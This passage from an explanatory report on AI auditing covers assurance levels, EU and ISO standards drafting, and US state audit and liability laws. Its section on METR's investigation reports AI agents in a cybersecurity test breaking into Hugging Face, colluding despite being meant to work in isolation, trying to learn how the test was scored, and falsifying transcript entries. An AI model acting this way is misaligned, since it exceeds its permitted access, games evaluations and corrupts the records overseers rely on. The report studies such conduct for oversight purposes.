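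Deep access is also of limited use if the scope is narrow. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, planned to have six people spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo's head of research has since complained that OpenAI limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Apollo is right, its staff could learn a great deal about that part but couldn't draw conclusions about OpenAI's training in general. An audit report therefore has to state its scope as well as its assurance level.

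### When a finding expires

Even a well-supported finding describes the past. Under the IAASB's rules, an accountant who examines a process ordinarily draws conclusions only about the period examined, not about whether the process will keep working. This limit matters far more for an AI model that changes every week than for a payroll system that changes once a year.

Suppose each weekly update independently has a 3% chance of undoing the finding. After 13 weeks, the chance that the finding still holds is 0.97¹³, or about 67%. By the end of the 90-day limit in the earlier example, readers would be relying on a result with about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The requirement therefore also made the result lapse as soon as the developer changed the model or its safeguards. But a developer that updates weekly would then need a new audit every week.

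Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine the parts that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, including the model's responses and settings. For the cyberattack claim, the auditor could automatically rerun the 300 requests after each update and interview staff once a year.

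A certificate's validity would depend on conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model. After a material change to any of them, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Accountants have thresholds for financial errors, but Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification in AI. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, because a developer can greatly alter a model's behavior by relaxing one filter or adding one tool.

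A better trigger for a review would be a change in test results, such as the model giving any meaningful help with an attack when the tests are automatically rerun. The auditor should compare each new version with the one originally audited, not just with last week's. Otherwise, a developer could end up with a very different model through many small changes, none of which triggers a review.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

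In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the most detailed outside examinations of a frontier developer so far, which makes it a useful test of the four levels.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about which models took part and how the agents reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the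 analysis (see the section on auditor independence).

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data. They also couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report.

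This access let METR establish that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that their main motive was probably to learn how the test was scored. These are positive findings based on direct evidence.

METR also checked whether that evidence was complete. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out this limitation, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and estimated that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

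METR could say less about whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR found no case in which agents had successfully altered the logs afterwards, but it could not rule this out. That conclusion is close to limited assurance, in which an auditor reports that "nothing has come to our attention". One report can therefore support different levels of confidence in different conclusions, and a standard should require auditors to state the level for each.

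Many important questions were out of scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood researcher's own summary, states that the team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the planned remedies. The team also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. According to the news site The Decoder, METR had argued a month earlier that such investigations should centre on what drove the misbehavior and how it arose from training and deployment. This investigation did not cover how the misbehavior arose in training.

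The investigation most resembles AAL-1, with some of the evidence expected at AAL-2. The staff interviews, internal records and check for missing data go beyond AAL-1. But six days is shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, and METR couldn't query the model, which auditors can do even at AAL-1. METR also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July. On the stricter usage, the work wasn't an audit, because METR had questions to answer but no pass-or-fail criteria for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a "third-party assessment", a more accurate term.

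The four levels mostly rank audits by how well they withstand deception by a company, but the investigation showed that an auditor who uses AI to examine AI also has to consider deception by the tool. There was too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. An auditor could reduce this risk by having an unrelated model repeat part of the analysis.

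### Assurance levels and safety

One objection to assurance levels is that they describe the auditor's effort, not the developer's safety. A customer who sees AAL-3 on one product and AAL-1 on another will probably assume that the AAL-3 product is safer, even if its more thorough audit found many faults. The evaluation levels of the Common Criteria, an older certification scheme for secure IT products, can be misread in the same way.

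Brundage and colleagues say that an assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Readers need to know the level, because a pass means little if the auditor could not have detected a failure. But Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes, so most published reports would be favourable. Customers would then have some reason to treat the level as a grade for the company. A standard could discourage this by requiring auditors to print the result for each criterion beside the level and to list the faults that the company fixed during the audit.

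It is also unclear how much more reliable the higher levels are. Brundage and colleagues describe which kinds of error each level should catch, but don't estimate how often auditors at that level would miss them. An oversight body could measure this by planting known faults in a test system and its records and counting how many auditors find. If auditors found 55 of 100 faults at AAL-1 and 60 at AAL-2, few companies would have reason to pay for the extra months of work.

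## AI audit standards being written ahead of the law

No agreed standard exists yet for auditing a frontier developer, but several groups have published documents that an auditor could use for part of the job. People who draft contracts and laws tend to borrow whatever text is available, so it matters how quickly each group works and who takes part.

### How Europe wrote its first AI Act standard

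The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 17 requires companies that provide these systems to run a quality-management system, and the Act leaves the details to standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for standards in 2023, before the Act passed.

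In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had ruled out adopting the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001. It had found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. The draft released for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), uses "quality" to mean compliance with the Act, whereas in ISO 9001 it also includes what customers expect.

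A European draft standard starts in a working group of experts. It then goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and outsiders can comment, and normally to a formal vote on the final text. In February 2025, while the drafts were still in the working groups, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

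The enquiry on the quality-management draft ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the stage record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. That reference gives the standard its legal effect (see the next section). It was published just under a year after the enquiry opened and more than three years after the Commission's request.

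The standard's scope changed during that year. The enquiry draft covered the "implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality-management system. The final version leaves out improvement and adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. All 34 member countries, including Britain and six others outside the EU, must adopt it unaltered as a national standard.

The enquiry draft's clause on testing is a good place to check whether two auditors would agree. A provider's test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and must describe the test conditions so that the tests are reproducible. An auditor can fail a provider whose plan lacks such measures or whose tests nobody could repeat. Other clauses require the provider to identify each version of its system and keep written evidence of the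 results. The draft therefore covers most of the six parts of a verifiable requirement.

But the company chooses the limit. In the cyberattack example, a developer could decide that its model must refuse at least 60% of the requests, measure 62% and satisfy the clause. The clause also calls for tests "aligned with best practices", and auditors might disagree about whether a 60% limit meets that requirement.

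The Commission's checklist for reviewing such standards is stricter. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should make compliance objectively verifiable. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A quality-management standard can hardly meet this last condition, because Article 17 is about the company. Firm limits for the product would have to come from the other standards in the programme, which are not finished.

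### The drafts still under way

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 more in development, according to the Luxembourg government data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that EN 18286 was the first standard written to support the AI Act.

The other drafts are well behind. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and is forecast to be published in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows the logging draft at the same stage.

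| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, in the Official Journal since October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency, human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
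| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias, datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had already agreed in October 2025 on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at enquiry could skip the formal vote. A month later, at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission was still pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards".

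Skipping the vote saves time, but JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious gap, the standard could take legal effect before anyone fixed it. EN 18286 went to a formal vote, so its drafters had a chance to act on comments first.

Finishing the standards one at a time also makes them hard to use together. For example, the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for testing accuracy, but by July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency. The editors may have corrected this in the final text, but a company that wants to follow EN 18286 now lacks most of the documents meant to go with it.

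*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the late preparation of standards as one reason for the changes. Even the complete set of standards would not explain how to audit a frontier developer, because the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### A standard for certifiers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, in July 2025. They had published ISO/IEC 42001, the standard those bodies certify against, 19 months earlier. In the meantime, certifiers worked under the general rules for management systems. Anthropic, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025.

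ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier to use auditors who are competent in AI. Two assessors from an accreditation body will agree on whether an auditor has a relevant degree, has taken a course and has sat in on earlier audits, but they may not agree on whether the auditor would notice that a test set consists mostly of rewordings. An accreditation body could find out by giving auditors a flawed test set and seeing who spots the flaw.

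SC 42, the international standards committee on AI, had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Two of the unfinished projects are closer to what a frontier auditor needs. ISO/IEC 42007 will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series will cover testing.

### Guidance from governments

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework in about 18 months, from a call for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. It published two drafts along the way. The framework lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

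One outcome under "measure" is that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. An auditor can check from meeting records whether they took part. But "regular" could mean every month or every two years, and a colleague from another team is as acceptable as an outside firm. This flexibility is useful in voluntary guidance because a hospital and a frontier developer can both work with it. It becomes a weakness if a law or contract treats the framework as a test that a company can pass.

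NIST is using "zero drafts" to try to combine its own way of working with the formal standards process. Its staff collect views from anyone who offers them, write a preliminary text and hand it to a standards body, which then starts its usual consensus process. One zero draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter from September, supports NIST's outline and builds on technical consensus among the Forum's member companies. A zero draft could save a committee months of work on a first version, though the committee can still change any part of it.

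NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests frontier models. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and it expects industry to lead the drafting.

The United States also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes formed in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In July 2026 the network issued guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). UK AISI, the British member, says this was the network's first such document and hopes that shared practices will make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

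Neither NIST nor the network had to win a ballot, yet neither was especially quick. The network took 20 months to produce its first guidance, though it did other work in that time. According to Roberts and Ziosi in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, so NIST's framework took about as long as the fastest of them. Much of the time apparently goes into agreeing on the content, and a government agency must also do this if it wants companies to follow the result voluntarily.

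### Private standards

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and much of it is about disclosing who the evaluator is, what the evaluation covered, how the developer limited access, and who controlled publication. Two auditors would usually agree on whether a report contains these facts. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in disclosed facts of this kind.

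Disclosure does not guarantee good access, however. An evaluator who had only two days with a public chatbot could honestly report that, and readers would have to judge how little weight the result deserved. Disclosure is still a sensible starting point for a young field, because evaluators can agree on what to disclose long before they agree on how much access is enough.

SOC 2 is an examination by accountants of a service company's controls. It always covers the AICPA's criteria for security, and the company can add the criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

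One of SOC 2's security criteria requires a company to control access to protected information in a way that meets the company's own objectives. An accountant can test this by taking a sample of people who left the company and checking when they lost access to its systems. The results are clearer when the company has made specific promises. If it promised to cut off access "promptly" rather than within a day, the accountant has to decide whether a week is too long.

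The AICPA's arrangement with AIUC adds the technical tests of AIUC-1 because SOC 2 was not designed to test how a model behaves. AIUC-1 requires retests every quarter, which is easy to verify because test reports carry dates, but this rule does not specify how hard the tests must be.

AIUC's business gives it mixed incentives. A company that insures AI agents loses money when they fail, so it has good reason to want tests that predict failures. It also needs customers, who would prefer tests they can pass.

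The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessment describes what member companies do or have considered. The Forum does not present it as a standard, and the report notes that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". Readers could still easily take its principles for requirements. One principle is that assessors should get relevant documents, test results and sometimes controlled access to a model, while the developer provides "only the minimum information necessary".

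Two auditors could not apply that principle consistently, because it leaves open who decides what is necessary. A developer may consider a summary of its test results enough when the assessor wants the full logs, and both could cite the principle. To make it verifiable, the Forum could start from its own list of what an assessor needs to repeat a developer's test. A standard could make that list the minimum and require the developer to give written reasons for withholding anything on it.

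The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are longer and more technical, but their control on harmful output, as noted earlier, has no pass condition.

| | Speed | Who can take part | Technical depth | Who writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC | 18 to 36 months at ISO, over three years for EN 18286 | National delegations, with public comment on drafts | Detailed on procedures, with limits often left to the company | Committee experts, subject to national votes |
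| NIST, the international network | About 18 to 20 months | Anyone who comments (NIST), member institutes (the network) | Outcomes and methods of evaluation | Government staff |
| AEF-1, AIUC-1, Frontier Model Forum, Cloud Security Alliance | Usually faster, with no fixed schedule | Whoever the organisation admits or consults | From disclosure rules to repeated technical tests | Evaluators, an underwriting company, developers or a security association |

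### Who sits on the committees

It is hard to find out who writes Europe's AI standards. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics on the interests represented in JTC 21, the committee drafting them. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Under a code of conduct, participants who share information from meetings that is not in the minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

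The committee's own inclusiveness group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, maintains that a few large companies dominate.

Both could be right, since "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and a headcount does not measure how many hours each expert puts in. The Commission also defends a large role for industry, arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. That is a fair argument for having many industry experts on the committee, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret.

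The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press standards bodies for more transparency.

Civil society has a place in JTC 21. Under EU law, four organisations represent consumers (ANEC), trade unions (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS) in standard-setting. SBS chairs the working group for the quality-management standard, and ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, while ECOS mostly just follows the work. Other groups, such as the children's-rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

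Trade unions have little formal power over the standards. National bodies cast the votes, and the unions do not have 34 experts to send to 34 countries, as ETUC (2026) pointed out in a presentation to CEN and CENELEC officers. ETUC can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it rarely does, and it described this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth". The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI, which is about the cost of one AAL-1 audit of a single AI system.

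The international committee has similar gaps. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts who write standards, use them or work on rival documents. The interviewees said the committee underrepresents civil society, small and medium-sized companies, and countries of the Global South, whose delegates often abstain. One interviewee contrasted experts whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, by which time ISO's quickest standards would be finished.

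Some interviewees also described large companies placing experts in several national committees at once. Because ISO and IEC count votes by country, this can be more effective than sending a large team from one country. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for variety, not as a representative sample.

Interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from standards committees. These companies have no tradition of attending and little commercial reason to start. A phone maker has to follow shared technical standards or its phones will not connect to the network, but a chatbot works without a shared safety standard. They put their effort into faster organisations instead. OpenAI, for example, helped found the Frontier Model Forum, so it has a channel to NIST's drafters without sending anyone to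 committee meetings.

This leaves the formal committees with too few of the people who know the most about frontier models. It also means those companies don't have to defend their positions to trade unions, consumer groups and other countries.

### Settled questions and leading-edge ones

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that bodies such as ISO stick to "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and write general standards on process and management. Industry consortia, government AI institutes and other specialised organisations would handle "leading-edge" questions, such as how to test a new model for a new danger. The formal standard would require a developer to test its model, and a specialised body would supply the test and revise it when necessary.

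One option is to leave AI audit standards to organisations that work faster than formal bodies such as ISO, which is roughly what happened with the internet. ISO tried to write internet standards in competition with a newer body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, and had little success. But internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, so they had a strong reason to write good ones. AI developers have much less reason to write demanding safety standards for themselves. Formal bodies can put some of the missing pressure on developers through existing certification systems and working relationships with governments.

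ISO has quicker procedures, including one in which an outside organisation writes a specification and submits it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these too slow for AI, and they warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to push through a text that suits it. Wider participation also has a drawback, as some interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed.

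The European programme fits their argument fairly well. Its first finished standard was on quality management, where the drafters could build on decades of experience with ISO 9001. The standards on bias, datasets and cybersecurity, where experts agree less, are taking longer. But the order also depends on administration. According to Smith, an international draft on logging had reached consensus before the quality-management draft went to enquiry, and it fell behind only because its ballot had not started.

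A more serious difficulty is that some old questions remain unsettled. Roberts and Ziosi studied standards for fairness in language models, and people were arguing about fairness long before language models existed. One interviewee pointed out that a system built to the American four-fifths rule, the threshold behind New York's impact ratios, would be illegal to use in Britain. More time in committee will not produce a number that satisfies both countries. A consortium could pick a number quickly, but it would have even less authority to do so than ISO.

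The same problem arises with the cyberattack test. A specialised body should work out how many clean results a given failure rate requires, and replace the requests when attackers find new methods. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much risk the public should bear for a useful product. If the formal standard leaves this rate to the specialised body, a handful of developers may end up choosing it. Every developer can choose its own if the standard leaves the rate to each company, as the European draft on quality management did with its acceptance limits. It would be better for the specialised body to propose a limit and publish its reasons, and for a government or a formal committee to approve the limit.

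## How voluntary standards acquire legal force

A company can ignore a voluntary standard until someone with power over the company starts to rely on it. A legislature can cite the standard in a law, a court can use it to judge whether the company was careful, and a government buyer or an insurer can write it into a contract. This is happening unusually early in AI, where some American laws already call for audit standards that nobody has agreed on yet.

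### Citing a standard in a law

Lawmakers often cite a technical standard instead of writing their own rules, a practice called incorporation by reference. A static reference makes one edition of the standard part of the law. That edition stays binding until the law changes, even after a better one comes out, as has happened with some American safety rules. A dynamic reference adopts whichever edition is current. This keeps the law up to date, but it lets a private committee change people's legal duties without a vote in the legislature.

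The EU cites a specific edition of EN 18286, the quality-management standard. If CEN and CENELEC revise the standard, the new edition has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a new reference in the Official Journal.

California's AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors, appears to contain a dynamic reference. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), licensed accountants satisfy several of the law's requirements if they follow their own professional rules, including the AICPA's attestation standards. The law names no edition, so it most naturally means the current one. If the AICPA rewrote those standards, California's rules for AI audits would change too.

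### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Article 40 of the AI Act gives harmonised standards legal weight without making them compulsory. If a company follows one, authorities must presume it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Suppose two companies sell hiring tools. One follows EN 18286, so an authority that doubts its quality management has to show what is wrong with it. The other has designed its own quality management system and has to show that it meets each requirement of Article 17. The second company may be just as careful, but it will spend more on lawyers. Most companies will therefore follow the standard even though they don't have to.

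The presumption covers only the subject of the standard. EN 18286 deals with quality management, so following it creates no presumption that the hiring tool is accurate.

Following a standard can also let a company avoid an outside audit. Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for this work. A weak standard for biometric systems would lower the requirements and also let providers skip the outside audit that might have caught the weakness.

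Frontier developers fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no harmonised standard. Until one exists, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. It calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, but a developer may skip this if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator.

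### When European standards are late

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an unsuitable text, Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" instead. These create the same presumption of conformity as a standard, but are harder to depart from, because a company that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

In 2026, the EU instead postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August that year. In its "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025, the Commission wanted the duties to begin only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, subject to a final deadline. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Under the amended Act, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products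 that EU safety law already covers.

Even if the cybersecurity standard comes out in January 2027 as forecast and the Commission cites it within three months, companies will have only about eight months to adapt. If the standard is delayed by another year, the duties will take effect without it, and each company will have to prove compliance in its own way. Fixed dates put useful pressure on the drafters, but they also give everyone a reason to accept a poor draft.

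### Evidence of reasonable care

Standards can also affect lawsuits that don't involve a regulator. Suppose a hospital loses its records in an attack planned with the help of version 4.1, the model in the earlier example, and sues the developer for negligence. The court must decide whether the developer took reasonable care. American courts generally let both sides cite industry standards on this question but don't treat them as decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either.

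California has a similar rule for AI. Under SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The developer could show the court its clean audit, and the hospital could reply that the auditor had tested only requests in plain English. The law also does not make a developer liable merely for failing to meet such a standard.

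### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives more protection, because a company that follows a named standard or procedure escapes some or all liability. SB 813 began as a safe harbour. The March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harms from any AI model certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By May, the bill offered a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care instead, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called the arrangement a "certification shield". The final law contains neither form of protection.

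Under the immunity, the hospital would lose even if it could prove carelessness. Under the presumption, it could still win, but only with evidence strong enough to overcome the certificate, such as emails showing that the developer's staff knew about a working attack and did nothing. Under the final law, the audit is one piece of evidence among many.

Supporters can argue that safe harbours give companies a reason to submit to audits that no law requires. But safe harbours also make a certificate so valuable that a developer facing a $100 million lawsuit could afford to approach many certifiers until it found a lenient one.

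Texas has had a narrower safe harbour since January 2026. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a company has a defence against the state's claims if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the latest version of NIST's risk framework for generative AI, or another recognised framework. Because NIST's guidance is flexible, a court may have to choose between experts who disagree on whether the company followed it.

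Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, so rules written in the EU could have affected whether a developer was liable in Illinois.

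### The audit mandate in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first law in the United States to require independent audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The text limits the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency, although the law firm Skadden describes it as covering the whole act. The audit therefore doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section.

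The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. For security reasons, the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. The act doesn't mention interviews or model testing, so a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

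The biggest gap concerns how to do the audit. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, which don't explain how to examine a safeguard against cyberattacks. The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase for AI or assign anyone to do so. It also did not set an assurance level or define "substantially" or "material".

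Most of the criteria come from the developer. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, in which it must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A voluntary standard can therefore become enforceable when a developer promises to follow it. If a developer states in its framework that its model refuses at least 95% of a set of attack requests, the auditor can check the figure and the attorney general can act on it. A promise to "test refusals regularly" carries much less legal risk, so developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

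The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A developer is more likely to buy a cheap audit that technically satisfies the act than to skip the audit altogether. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, so skipping it could in principle save money in the first year, but the developer would risk bad publicity and the higher penalty for repeat violations. OpenAI and Anthropic also both publicly supported the bill.

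Illinois also lets developers comply with its act by following federal rules or guidance instead. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are substantially equivalent to the act or stricter, including on third-party audits. A developer that declares its intent to follow one complies with the act to the extent that it meets the federal text, and violates the act if it falls short. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become legally binding in Illinois for developers that declare they will follow it.

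### Registers and licences for auditors

Illinois required AI audits before there was an agreed way to do them, while California first addressed who would do the auditing. In its July 2026 analysis, *SB 813*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills that originally required independent AI audits, none of which had become law with the requirement intact. Legislators removed a yearly audit requirement from one of them, SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers. Business groups had argued in a letter on AB 1405 that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and which standards they must apply.

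SB 813 addresses part of that problem. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The June version of the bill would have had a state commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, and review both every year. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The law doesn't specify what an audit must test or what result counts as a pass, and it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

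From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a register before they sell or conduct audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list the standards they apply, explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, and report gaps in the evidence they received. They must also follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only where appropriate ones exist. The law sets no minimum number of users for a standard to count as widely recognised. Auditors don't have to pass an exam to register, and the state must make clear that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for violations, but must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest them.

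A licence would be stricter because auditors would need approval before starting work. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition. Virginia has not yet decided which agency would issue licences, what competence they would require, or which audits would need a licensed auditor.

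Congress is considering a national version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations and set their standards of practice. Large developers would have to hire one twice a year and give it access to records and also to staff, which Illinois does not expressly require. Trahan was also among the sponsors of a bipartisan bill introduced in July. MLex (2026) reported in September that Congress had not yet passed federal legislation.

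### Government contracts and insurance

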